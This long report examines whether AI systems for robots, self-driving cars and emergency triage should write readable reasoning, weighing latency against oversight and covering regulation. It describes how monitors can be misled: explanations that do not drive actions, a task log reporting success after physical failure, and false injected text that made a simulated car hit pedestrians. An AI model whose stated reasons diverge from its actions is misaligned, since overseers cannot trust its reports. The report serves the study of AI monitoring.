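The verbalizer is mainly for training, and the robot can run without it. A developer can switch it on to get a description of what the vectors contain, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate details. They add that these errors don't affect the robot's actions, because the action model never uses the verbalizer's text. Oversight is still a problem, since the description can be wrong while the robot works perfectly, or sound harmless while the robot does something harmful. But the description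 comes from vectors that help produce the movement, so it is more closely connected to the cause than an explanation the model makes up when asked. A developer could test how closely by altering the vectors and checking whether the description and the movement change together.

### Learning from the words without using them

Lu and colleagues asked whether a robot that has learned to reason in words needs to use those words when it acts. On each of four benchmarks they trained three versions of a model:

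- **Explicit Reasoning** writes its reasoning first, and the action expert draws on that text when it chooses movements.
- **TacitVLA** learns to write the same reasoning from the same examples, but its action expert can't draw on the text.
- **No Reasoning** has the same design but never sees reasoning text in training.

An attention mask is a grid of permissions that sets which parts of the input each part of a model can use. Explicit Reasoning and TacitVLA differ in one cell of that grid and share their data, prompts and training settings, so any difference in their results should come from using the reasoning text when acting. TacitVLA can still benefit from the reasoning, because learning to predict it changes the backbone that the action expert relies on. Deng and colleagues used a similar idea in a maths model that learned from worked solutions and then answered directly.

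Two of the benchmarks, RoboMME and RMBench, test memory, with tasks such as pressing a button a set number of times. LIBERO-Plus repeats the LIBERO tasks in 10,030 cases, with changes to things such as lighting or camera position. PhysicalAI-AV tests driving in 441 simulated scenes.

| Benchmark | No Reasoning | Explicit Reasoning | TacitVLA | Delay, Explicit Reasoning | Delay, TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
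| RoboMME, counting tasks | 79.2% | 81.5% | 82.7% | 220 ms | 127 ms |
| RMBench, four tasks | 60.4% | 77.0% | 77.5% | 236–294 ms | 169–171 ms |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% | 497 ms | 147 ms |
| PhysicalAI-AV, driving score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 269 ms | 127 ms |

TacitVLA performed about as well as Explicit Reasoning on all four and was as fast as No Reasoning. Writing the reasoning text took 53% of each call in driving and 70% on LIBERO. On LIBERO-Plus, keeping the text would add 350 milliseconds per call and improve performance by 0.6 percentage points. That delay, the monitorability tax, is more than twice as long as the rest of the call.

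Some differences don't show up in the averages. When Lu and colleagues changed the camera position, Explicit Reasoning succeeded 51.5% of the time and TacitVLA 42.2%, barely better than No Reasoning. When they degraded the camera image, TacitVLA succeeded 60.0% of the time and Explicit Reasoning 51.1%. In driving, Explicit Reasoning caused a collision in 5.5% of runs, TacitVLA in 6.7% and No Reasoning in 6.9%. The gap between Explicit Reasoning and TacitVLA is about five of the 441 scenes, and TacitVLA had fewer collisions overall, counting those that were not its fault. So using the text may still help in some situations, even if it doesn't raise the overall score.

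These scores also don't seem to penalise delay, because a simulator can pause until the model responds. Explicit Reasoning missed the 250-millisecond deadline on LIBERO, and in driving even the fastest version took 127 milliseconds when the simulator needed a new decision every 100. On a real robot or car, the slower version would probably do worse than it does in the table.

### What an overseer would learn from the text

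In TacitVLA's household and driving tasks, the robot normally moves without writing an explanation, and any explanation it does write can't influence the movement it accompanies. Lu and colleagues generated some explanations afterwards to illustrate their results. One describes the car as keeping its distance from the vehicle in front "because a slower truck is ahead in the same lane". The researchers suggest that such text could help people interpret the system where safety matters.

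By the definition used here, this is an after-the-fact explanation. It comes from the same backbone that informs the action, so it probably reflects what the model detected in the scene. A monitor could use it to spot contradictions, such as text describing a clear road while the car brakes hard. But the explanation's "because" is unsupported, since the car would have done the same thing if the model had written something else or nothing.

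Writing the text after the action can also delay the robot. On LIBERO, writing it takes roughly 340 milliseconds, but the robot finishes its current movements in 250. If the same chip writes the text and chooses the actions, the next decision comes about 90 milliseconds late. A developer could avoid this by having the model write text for only some of the steps or by adding a second chip.

Explicit Reasoning is harder to judge. Its action expert can use the text, and the experiment shows only that a separately trained model can do as well without it. A researcher could test whether the action expert uses the text by changing "alphabet soup" to "tomato sauce" just before the robot acts and seeing whether the arm goes to the other can. If it doesn't, a monitor that reads the text is checking a description of the robot's behaviour that doesn't control it.

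The text clearly matters on the memory tasks. After each step, TacitVLA adds the subtask it is working on to a written list, which becomes part of its input for later steps. In one task the robot has to press buttons a given number of times, and the current image doesn't show how many presses it has made. TacitVLA succeeded 74.3% of the time with the list and 7.7% without it.

This gives a monitoring program something useful to read, because the robot's next decisions depend on these short entries. On RoboMME, TacitVLA writes its entry in 93 milliseconds while the robot carries out 800 milliseconds of movement. The monitoring program then has about 700 milliseconds to read the entry and stop the robot before its next set of movements.

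Even so, the list records what the robot attempted, not what happened. A failed grasp produces the same entry as a successful one. In every button task that TacitVLA failed, the list was correct but the number of physical presses was wrong, so an overseer who read only the list would have concluded that the robot had succeeded.

The LIBERO notes appear at 50 words every 250 milliseconds, so only a program could read them live. A person could read them after an accident, but would then need to know whether the notes influenced the robot's actions.

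### A slow planner and a fast controller

A developer can also split the work between a slow model that plans and a fast one that moves the robot. If the planner writes its instructions in words, such as "pick up the red cube", the controller has to act on them and a monitor can read them first. A voice assistant that passes hard questions to a larger model splits the work in a similar way.

Lu and colleagues quote earlier results suggesting that words of this kind steer the robot. On the RoboMME counting tasks, systems in which a second model wrote the subtasks succeeded between 38% and 49% of the time, but success rose to about 83% when the simulator supplied the correct subtasks. The controllers could do the work, but the second model often gave them the wrong instructions, so a monitor that caught a wrong instruction could have prevented a wrong action. TacitVLA reached 82.7% without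 a second model, which shows why developers look for alternatives.

But the planner doesn't have to use words. Figure AI, a US company that makes humanoid robots, built its Helix model around this division of labour between planner and controller. The company's *Helix* announcement presents this design as a way around the trade-off between language models, which are general but slow, and robot controllers, which are fast but narrow. According to the model catalogue Curiosity, the original Helix planner ran 7 to 9 times a second and passed the controller an internal vector, so a monitor that intercepted the message would find a list of numbers.

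The newer Helix 02 has three layers, which Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes:

| Layer | Rate | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Slow | Interprets the scene and the instruction, and plans the order of actions |
| System 1 | 200 times a second | Sets target positions for the joints of the whole body |
| System 0 | 1,000 times a second | Handles balance, contact and coordination |

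If System 2 still runs about eight times a second, each of its plans covers 25 sets of joint targets and 125 balance corrections. Even if it wrote every plan in plain English, a reader would learn that the robot meant to put a plate in the dishwasher, but not how hard it would grip the plate or how close its elbow would come to someone's face. The lower layers that control the joints and balance could easily injure someone while carrying out a harmless written plan.

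Engineers have also lost some readability in the lowest layer, though it never involved a chain of thought. According to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, Figure AI reports that System 0, a neural network with 10 million parameters, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for balance and coordination. An engineer could read that code and find the rule behind a movement. The Decoder also notes that the company did not disclose error rates or the number of attempts for its dishwasher demonstration.

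Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further in *LaST0*, designing the slow part to work without words from the start. Its planner predicts, as internal vectors, what the camera will see, how the scene will be arranged in three dimensions and where the robot will be over the next few steps. In their tests, the planner ran once for every four actions. The whole system made 15.4 decisions a second, against 1.1 for CoT-VLA, an earlier model that generates an image of its next goal before it acts. LaST0 also succeeded on 82% of simulated trials, against 66% for CoT-VLA. But it produces no text, nor an image like CoT-VLA's that would show a person where the robot was trying to get to.

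### What the safety rules require

Robot safety rules are mostly like the trading rules: they limit what a machine can do and rarely require it to explain its actions. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218 (revised in 2025), covers emergency stops, limits on speed and force, the distance a robot must keep from people, and the reliability of the safety controls. A manufacturer can meet much of the standard with a separate safety controller that slows or stops the arm when a scanner detects a person nearby. That controller works the same way whether or not the model directing the arm writes out its reasoning.

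The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, comes closer to requiring reasons. Where relevant, machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy must give their operators an understandable account of what they are going to do and why.

That requirement is part of the ergonomics rules and is meant to help people work safely beside the machine. A spoken message such as "moving left to fetch a box" might well satisfy it. The regulation doesn't require the stated reason to be the one that produced the movement, so text from a verbalizer, or text that TacitVLA writes after it has chosen an action, could probably satisfy it too. It is also unclear whether a model counts as self-evolving if it stops learning before the manufacturer sells it.

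The regulation also requires records from software that performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year, so that authorities can check that the machine complies. The regulation doesn't require the data to be in words, so a log of sensor readings and outputs would probably be enough. A model that only decides how to stack plates would fall outside this rule if a separate system handled safety. Manufacturers have another reason to keep such a model separate from the safety system, because a safety component that relies on self-evolving machine learning needs an outside assessment before sale.

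Humanoids make that separation harder. Cutting the power to an arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safe, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto someone. ISO has started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to keep their balance. If a network like System 0 has to keep running during an emergency stop, it becomes part of the safety function. The EU's recording rule could then apply to it, and the record would be up to 1,000 sets of numbers a second.

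## Self-driving cars, where some makers keep the words and others drop them

Developers usually give a driving model about 100 milliseconds to make each decision. At 100 km/h, a car covers 2.8 metres in that time. The model plans a path a few seconds ahead, so when a decision is late, the car keeps following the earlier path, which is based on old images. If a child has just stepped into the road, every extra 100 milliseconds at that speed adds 2.8 metres to the stopping distance.

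A driving model has to process its images and reason in about the time the robot arm on LIBERO had for reasoning alone. Makers disagree about whether to use any of that time to generate words. NVIDIA, which sells chips and software to car makers, has published a model that writes a sentence or two of reasoning before each path it plans. The Chinese car maker XPeng has removed language from the processing between the cameras and the steering.

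### NVIDIA's chain of causation

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its model, calls this text a chain of causation. Each chain names a driving decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and the things in view that led to it. In one example, the car is "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers". Driving explanations in earlier collections were often vague ("be cautious") or cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and some mentioned events that happened after the decision. To prevent this, NVIDIA's human labellers first mark what matters in the two seconds before a decision, and only then watch the next six seconds to see what the driver did.

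The model plans a path as follows:

1. The backbone processes the camera images and the car's recent motion.
2. It writes the reasoning.
3. A separate action expert starts from a random series of accelerations and turns, and refines it in several rounds into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. In each round it can draw on the backbone's internal record of the images, the motion and the reasoning text.

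The action expert also receives the images, so its path can contradict the text. When NVIDIA trained the model with a reward only for good reasoning, as graded by another AI model, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but a score for how well the text matched the driving fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for matching raised that score to 0.85. A developer who improves only the text can therefore get better explanations that match the car's driving less well.

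Reasoning improved the model's path predictions. On difficult recorded scenes, NVIDIA had the model predict six paths and measured how far the best one was, on average, from the path the driver took. The error was 0.994 metres without reasoning and 0.868 with it. A version that wrote short action labels, such as "gentle decelerate", achieved about half that improvement, with an error of 0.928 metres.

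In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the rate at which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. The rate of close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. NVIDIA reports this as a 25% reduction, but the difference is less than one scenario and well within the margin of error.

### Where the 99 milliseconds come from

NVIDIA gives the model's total delay as 99 milliseconds, just inside the usual limit:

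| Step | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the images | 3.4 ms | 3.4 ms |
| Process the full input | 16.5 ms | 16.5 ms |
| Write 40 tokens of reasoning | none | 70 ms |
| Generate the path | 8.8 ms | 8.8 ms |
| Total | 29 ms | 99 ms |

The breakdown of this figure comes from a benchmark on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card. The paper's summary links the figure to road tests, and NVIDIA did drive a test car through city streets with the model. The benchmark shows that the model can meet the deadline on that card, but a production car may have a slower computer. Generating the words accounts for 70% of the delay, and a car at 100 km/h travels 1.9 metres in the time they take. The words also leave only a millisecond for a monitor, so a monitor could stop the later part of a path but not its start.

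*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a far longer delay for the public version on a DGX Spark, a compact desktop computer. Planning one path took about 4 seconds. Writing took one to two of those seconds, because the model usually wrote 11 to 20 tokens at about 10 tokens per second. Even without the words, it would have missed the deadline by a wide margin. NVIDIA's benchmark implies about 570 tokens per second, and differences in hardware, software and model size could all contribute to the gap.

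Developers often want several paths to choose from, and Alpamayo writes separate reasoning for each. Six paths took 13.33 seconds on the DGX Spark. Jeon and colleagues had the model reason once and use the result for all six. The paths still differed because each started from different random numbers. Together with a faster way of generating the paths, this cut the time to 4.10 seconds. Most of the time saved came from not processing the same images six times, since writing six texts at once took only about a third longer than writing one. The error of the best path rose only slightly, from 0.725 to 0.743 metres.

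Generating one text for six possible paths takes less computation than generating six, and an overseer has only one explanation to read. However, if the same text can lead to six different paths, it can't explain why the car took one and not another.

Another way to save time is to write the same text faster. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (Dinh, 2026) observes that most of Alpamayo's words are routine and follow from how the car has been moving, while a few depend on something new in the images. Giving the routine words to a faster component made the reasoning step about four times as fast. On NVIDIA's benchmark, that would reduce the total time from 99 milliseconds to about 46.

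Other driving models that reason in text are much slower. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) reports 1.57 seconds for its own model, Curious-VLA, which writes an explanation of about 100 words. It lists times between 1.31 and 9.31 seconds for versions of an earlier model, AutoVLA. These are the distances a car would cover at 100 km/h while it waited:

| Model | Delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 design without reasoning, workstation card | 29 ms | 0.8 m |
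| Alpamayo-R1, workstation card | 99 ms | 2.8 m |
| Curious-VLA | 1.57 s | 44 m |
| Alpamayo 1, DGX Spark | about 4 s | 111 m |
| AutoVLA, slowest version | 9.31 s | 259 m |

Jeon and colleagues point out that a slow model can still be useful alongside a fast one that does the driving. Some voice assistants and robots divide the work the same way.

### Changing the words to see whether the car responds

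In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' written reasoning affects their driving by replacing the text while the car drove in a simulator. They first removed each model's text and put the same text back, which did not change the driving, so any change after they substituted different text came from the new words.

On an empty road, text about a car ahead made Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, travel 20 metres less than usual over six seconds. An instruction to accelerate made it plan to go slightly further. The effects on Alpamayo-R1 were three to five times weaker, probably because it had less training in matching its driving to its text.

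The third model, ORION, produced text that usually agreed with its driving, because both responded to the same images. When the researchers took a passage that made it brake and shuffled the words into nonsense, it braked just as much. Repeating the single word "depicts" slowed it nearly twice as much as the original passage. An overseer who only compared the text with the driving would have wrongly judged ORION the most trustworthy model.

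Text that controls the car can also cause a crash. When researchers gave Alpamayo 1.5 false text saying the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It ignored the false text when a stopped car blocked the lane, and with its own text it always stopped. The simulator's images differ from the real footage NVIDIA trained on, which probably made the model rely more on the text, so the effect on a real road may be smaller. Still, the result gives makers a safety reason to weaken the link between text and steering, though a monitor would then learn less from the text.

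### XPeng, Tesla and Waymo

XPENG (2025) announced its second-generation system, VLA 2.0, on 5 November and said it had eliminated the "language translation" step. The model converts camera images into internal tokens and then into driving commands. Besides speed, another attraction is that XPENG can train the model on nearly 100 million unlabelled video clips, while NVIDIA needed 700,000 clips with written reasoning. XPENG claims that drivers now go 13 times as far on complex narrow roads before they have to take over.

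XPeng planned to release the system to early users by the end of December 2025 and to all its Ultra models in the first quarter of 2026. In late February, TechNode's *Volkswagen becomes launch customer for XPeng's VLA 2.0 model* (2026) still described the debut as upcoming. Deliveries outside China are due in 2027, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng and Volkswagen partner for VLA 2.0 autonomous driving system debut*.

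TechNode also reports that XPeng, though it has dropped the words, claims the system still reasons internally. The company's planned robotaxi has a separate vision-language model for communicating with passengers and pedestrians. A passenger who asked why the car had braked would get an answer from a model that wasn't driving.

Tesla describes its driving software as a single neural network that turns camera images into steering and acceleration. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, said in October 2025 that the network could also produce explanations in language and a three-dimensional view of the car's surroundings. These outputs help engineers inspect the system, but the network may produce the explanations after it has decided how to drive.

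In December 2025, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, described a system in which one part reacts quickly to sensor data and a vision-language model based on Gemini interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning car in the road. Both feed a network that plans the path, and another layer checks the plan. The vision-language model can pass on its conclusions without putting them into words, whereas Waymo's earlier research model EMMA wrote a four-part explanation before giving its path.

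### Latent reasoning on the road

Xiaomi, the electronics and car maker, has gone furthest in publishing how such a system might work. *Xiaomi OneVL* (Lu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reasons in a single step, using internal vectors rather than words. Earlier driving models that reasoned in vectors had been less accurate than models that wrote out their reasoning. The *OneVL* model card attributes this to training the vectors to represent only language, which captures labels for a scene better than how things in it move.

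OneVL adds two decoders, one that turns the vectors into text and one that turns them into predicted images, so the vectors have to hold both kinds of information. *LaST-VLA* (2026) similarly found that latent reasoning made planning worse without this kind of guidance, so it guided the reasoning with information about geometry and motion.

According to the project page for Xiaomi's *OneVL*, the model is more accurate than one that writes out its reasoning and as fast as one that answers immediately. It scores 88.84 on NAVSIM, a test of planned paths, and its average error on another benchmark, Impromptu, is 1.34 metres.

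In November, Xiaomi published a larger system, Xiaomi-Drive-o1 (*DriveFoundry*, 2026). It splits its work into five tasks: perceiving the scene, identifying causes, proposing paths, predicting their consequences and scoring them. It passes vectors instead of text between tasks. The model starts by proposing and scoring a few paths, and does the other tasks only if it predicts that they will improve the result enough to justify the time. In a small version of the model, this gave nearly the same results as always doing all five tasks, with 28% of the tokens.

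Xiaomi compared its system with NVIDIA's in 1,607 simulated scenarios:

| Model | Parameters | Close encounters | Left the road | Distance between incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 9.8 billion | 20.7% | 19.9% | 0.32 km |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 21.9% | 10.3% | 0.44 km |
| Xiaomi-Drive-o1 | 9 billion | 19.1% | 9.8% | 0.38 km |

Xiaomi's model had fewer incidents than the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super but also made less progress along its routes. The models differ in training data and design, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dropping written reasoning, but it does show that a maker can drop it and remain competitive. Lu and colleagues reached a similar result with TacitVLA in a more controlled comparison. Xiaomi's model made ten decisions a second in a test car with a desktop graphics card.

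The model can also produce a written explanation. In a blind review of 298 difficult scenes, reviewers accepted 84.2% of its explanations and 78.5% of Alpamayo 2 Super's. They judged whether the text identified the right causes and decisions, not whether it had influenced the driving.

Some designs fall between sentences and vectors. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) replaces the sentences with two to six tokens that each stand for a driving intention, which the model uses to generate its path. Writing six tokens takes about a seventh as long as writing 40. An engineer with a list of the tokens' meanings could read what the car intended, but not most of its reasons. The model in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) alternates between proposing a second of driving and predicting the result as vectors. An overseer could plot the movements it considered, but could not read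 why it rejected them.

### Who would read a car's reasoning

A model that writes 40 tokens of reasoning ten times a second produces about 300 words a second, so a screen could show a passenger only an occasional sentence. A robotaxi passenger usually can't take the wheel anyway. With driver assistance, where a person must be ready to take over, a warning sound is more useful to the driver than a written explanation.

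Engineers have more use for the text because they can read it after a drive. When an early version of Alpamayo-R1 drove towards a construction site, its text described following a red car and didn't mention the barriers. NVIDIA learned from this that the model had missed the barriers, which might not have been clear from the path alone.

A crash investigator needs a record from the car. Many cars have an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed, braking and seat belt use for a few seconds around a crash. US rules set a standard of five seconds before the crash at two readings a second. A rule issued in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. The recorder can show that a car didn't brake, but not whether its software failed to detect a pedestrian or detected one and predicted they would stop.

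Investigators depend on the maker's own logs for that. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The logs showed that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change disrupted its prediction of where she was going. The software had no chain of thought, but engineers had built it from separate parts for detection, prediction and planning, so investigators could find the mistake in the messages between those parts. A single network that turns camera images into steering may have no such messages to save. Written reasoning could give investigators some of the missing information, provided that it influences the driving.

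Storing the text would be easy. At 400 tokens a second, an hour of driving produces about 6 megabytes, far less than the video. To rerun a decision and test what caused it, an investigator would also need the images, the exact version of the model, and the random numbers that Alpamayo's paths start from.

### What road rules require

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention, requires a separate data storage system that records when the automated driving software switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. These records help investigators establish whether the person or the software was driving. The entries are times and event codes, so a car that produces no written reasoning can comply.

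A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. The draft requires a maker to run a safety management system, present a structured argument that its vehicle is safe, and report problems once the vehicle is on the road, and officials would also test the vehicle. Readable reasoning could support the safety argument, for example by showing that the car slows for the right reasons. But a maker could rely on test results instead, and the draft doesn't require its model to reason in words.

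In the US, makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which don't cover how driving software reaches a decision. A federal order, as revised in June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was on within the 30 seconds beforehand. They have five days to report the most serious ones. On the form, companies describe the crash and list what kinds of data exist, such as video or recorder data, so they can complete it even if their system doesn't reason in words.

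The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for how automated vehicles drive. An authorised vehicle must travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it, and the government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The Act also comes closest to giving someone the right to a car's reasoning. Companies will have to share safety information with regulators, and withholding or falsifying it is an offence in some circumstances. Special inspectors will be able to investigate incidents and demand evidence, which would probably include any reasoning the car has stored. The Act doesn't require the car to produce readable reasoning, so a maker that drops the words would have less to hand over.

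## Emergency triage, where minutes matter and a clinician must keep up

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. It starts with the emergency call and continues at the hospital, where a nurse or doctor decides whom to treat first. Deadlines range from about a minute to more than an hour, so a language model nearly always has time to write out its reasoning. But the clinician acting on its advice may have a dozen other patients and no time to read that reasoning.

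### Four deadlines

When someone phones about a person who has collapsed, the call handler has to work out whether the person's heart has stopped and, if so, talk the caller through chest compressions. The American Heart Association's goal is to recognise a cardiac arrest within about 90 seconds. A triage nurse usually has two to five minutes to sort a patient on arrival. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, international guidelines from 2021 call for antibiotics within an hour in the most urgent cases. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, hospitals aim to have a clot-removing device in use within 90 minutes of arrival, according to *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

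Suppose that talking, examining and scanning use up nine-tenths of each deadline. At 100 tokens per second, the remaining tenth still leaves room for a lot of text. The last column shows how much a clinician could read in the same time, at 240 words a minute:

| Task | Deadline | Tokens the model could write | Words a clinician could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a cardiac arrest by phone | 90 s | 900 | 36 |
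| Sort a patient on arrival | 3 min | 1,800 | 72 |
| Start antibiotics for sepsis | 60 min | 36,000 | 1,440 |
| Start removing a clot | 90 min | 54,000 | 2,160 |

A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the model generates text about 19 times as fast as a person reads, and faster chips would widen that gap.

Slow connections can leave a model less time to answer. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a comparison of ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3, reports that using the models through their websites caused delays that made them unsuitable for emergencies. A hospital could avoid much of this delay by building a model into its own record system.

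The reading column is optimistic because it assumes the clinician has only one patient's alert to read. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked a widely used sepsis warning made by Epic, a supplier of hospital records software. It raised alerts in 18% of 38,455 hospital stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight patients who set off an alert had sepsis, so if every alert had come with a page of reasoning, staff would have had to read about seven pages on patients without sepsis for each page on a patient with it. Attention also declines over a shift. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which tired emergency doctors stopped clicking on an accurate AI tool.

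A short reason might still be worth the time. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, published in 2021, software listened to emergency calls and alerted some of the call handlers when it detected a likely cardiac arrest. Handlers recognised 93.1% of arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than one in five alerts were right, so handlers had good grounds to discount them. The alerts came without reasons. A line such as "caller describes occasional gasps, no normal breathing" would take two or three seconds to read, and the handler could check it by asking the caller. Nobody tested alerts with reasons, so they might not have helped either.

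### Eleven minutes saved on a stroke

Doctors treat many large-artery strokes by threading a catheter up to the brain and pulling out the clot, a procedure called thrombectomy. Patients do worse the longer it takes to start. Much of the delay comes from coordination, since someone has to notice the blockage on a scan and then bring together the people who do the procedure. The company Viz.ai sells software that speeds this up:

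1. The hospital's CT scanner sends images of the brain's arteries to a server.
2. A neural network decides whether a large artery is blocked.
3. If it is, the stroke team gets an alert on their phones.
4. The team looks at the images in the same app and uses it to message each other.

The first two steps take less than five minutes on average.

In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues tested the software at four hospitals around Houston. They switched the alerts on at one hospital at a time, six weeks apart, in random order except that the main academic hospital went last. They did not randomise individual patients because staff would never have known whether to expect an alert. They compared 140 patients treated before the software was fully in use with 103 treated afterwards.

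The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell from 100 minutes to 88. After adjusting for age, sex and stroke severity, the researchers estimated a reduction of 11.2 minutes, with a margin of error from about 4 to 18. There was no clear difference in disability after 90 days, though the trial was probably too small to show one. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but the 11 minutes saved seem unlikely to explain all of that drop. The researchers suggest that the later patients may have had somewhat less dangerous strokes.

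The hospitals introduced the alerts and the group messaging together, so the trial can't separate their effects. Staff may also have moved faster because colleagues could see when the alert had arrived. Other studies with weaker designs found similar savings. Akhter and colleagues, one of whom worked for Viz.ai, reported faster treatment when they compared patients at one hospital before and after it introduced the software. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a review, cites another before-and-after study, in which treatment at the main hospital started 15 minutes sooner and transfers from smaller hospitals took 37 minutes less. Hospitals are always trying to speed up stroke care, so some of the gains in these before-and-after studies might have happened without the software.

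The neural network classifies images and has no chain of thought, so the developer had no readable reasoning to remove. Adding an explanation would cause little delay. Forty tokens, the length of one of Alpamayo's explanations, would take 0.4 seconds in a process that lasts up to five minutes. But a stroke specialist can do better by checking the scan, which shows whether the artery is blocked, regardless of why the software flagged it. This safeguard is weakest when the software misses a clot, because no alert prompts anyone to look early and the patient depends on the radiologist's usual reading.

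### Language models that sort patients

A doctor can't check as directly whether one patient can safely wait longer than another, so the model's reasons would be more useful for this decision. Language models can at least write some reasons.

One of the largest tests so far comes from Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*. They took 39,375 cases from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, and gave seven models the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. Each model had to assign one of five urgency levels, choose a clinic and predict whether the patient would be admitted. The researchers compared the answers with those of the emergency doctors, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For urgency, the score counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.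 These are five of the seven models:

| Model | Agreement on urgency | Agreement on clinic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 0.615 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 0.597 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 0.416 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 0.229 |

GPT-5 Thinking, which writes a chain of thought before it answers, did better on both tasks than GPT-5 Instant, which answers directly. The gap was larger for the choice of clinic. Dropping the chain of thought here would therefore probably reduce accuracy, though the two versions may differ in other ways. Three models from other developers comfortably beat both versions, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice between GPT-5 versions.

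All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. The doctors' decisions are also an imperfect standard, because Nedos and colleagues did not follow the patients to see who became seriously ill. Still, it is worrying that Claude Sonnet 4, though good at sending eye patients to the eye clinic, was poor at picking out those who needed the shock room, which takes the most critical cases.

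The prompt asked for only the three answers, in spreadsheet format. If a hospital used it, the nurse would see a number without any reasons, even if the developer had spent time and money on a long chain of thought.

Smaller or narrower tests give higher scores that are hard to compare. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini pairs of notes drawn from 228,104 children's visits. It picked the more urgent case 73% of the time, and did better when the gap in urgency was larger. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89%, but on only 50 invented cases. Half of those cases needed immediate emergency care, so always sending the patient to hospital would have scored 50%.

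Many hospital triage tools are statistical models that produce a risk score and no text. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. In four studies of adult emergency patients, the AI models on average ranked a patient who became critically ill above one who didn't about 87% of the time. The reviewers caution that this doesn't show that the models improve patient outcomes or work well at the cut-off a hospital would use. There is less evidence from actual use, but it is encouraging. Cheng (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises Taylor and colleagues' study of one such tool. Nurses who used it were better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

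AI models can perform well on average and still treat some patients unfairly. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center paired real emergency patients who looked equally sick on arrival, though only one of each pair later got worse. They asked AI models which patient to see first, then changed a single detail in the record. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that, over 221,556 tests, one stigmatising detail moved some high-risk patients down the queue.

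A nurse might catch this if the model wrote that the label had lowered the patient's rank, but the model may well not write that. In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's triage cases, the reasoning often gave no sign of the detail that had changed the answer. The Texas researchers found the bias without any written reasoning, and a hospital could rerun cases the same way from an action log.

### When US law asks for reasons

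US law gives developers an incentive to explain their software's advice, but mainly for decisions that can wait. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and these can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that helps health professionals make decisions if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
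2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports the professional's judgement with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct it.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The fourth criterion is close to a legal requirement for readable reasoning. However, the FDA said in guidance reissued on 29 January 2026 that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet this criterion, because a professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the advice. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers how the agency interprets the law.

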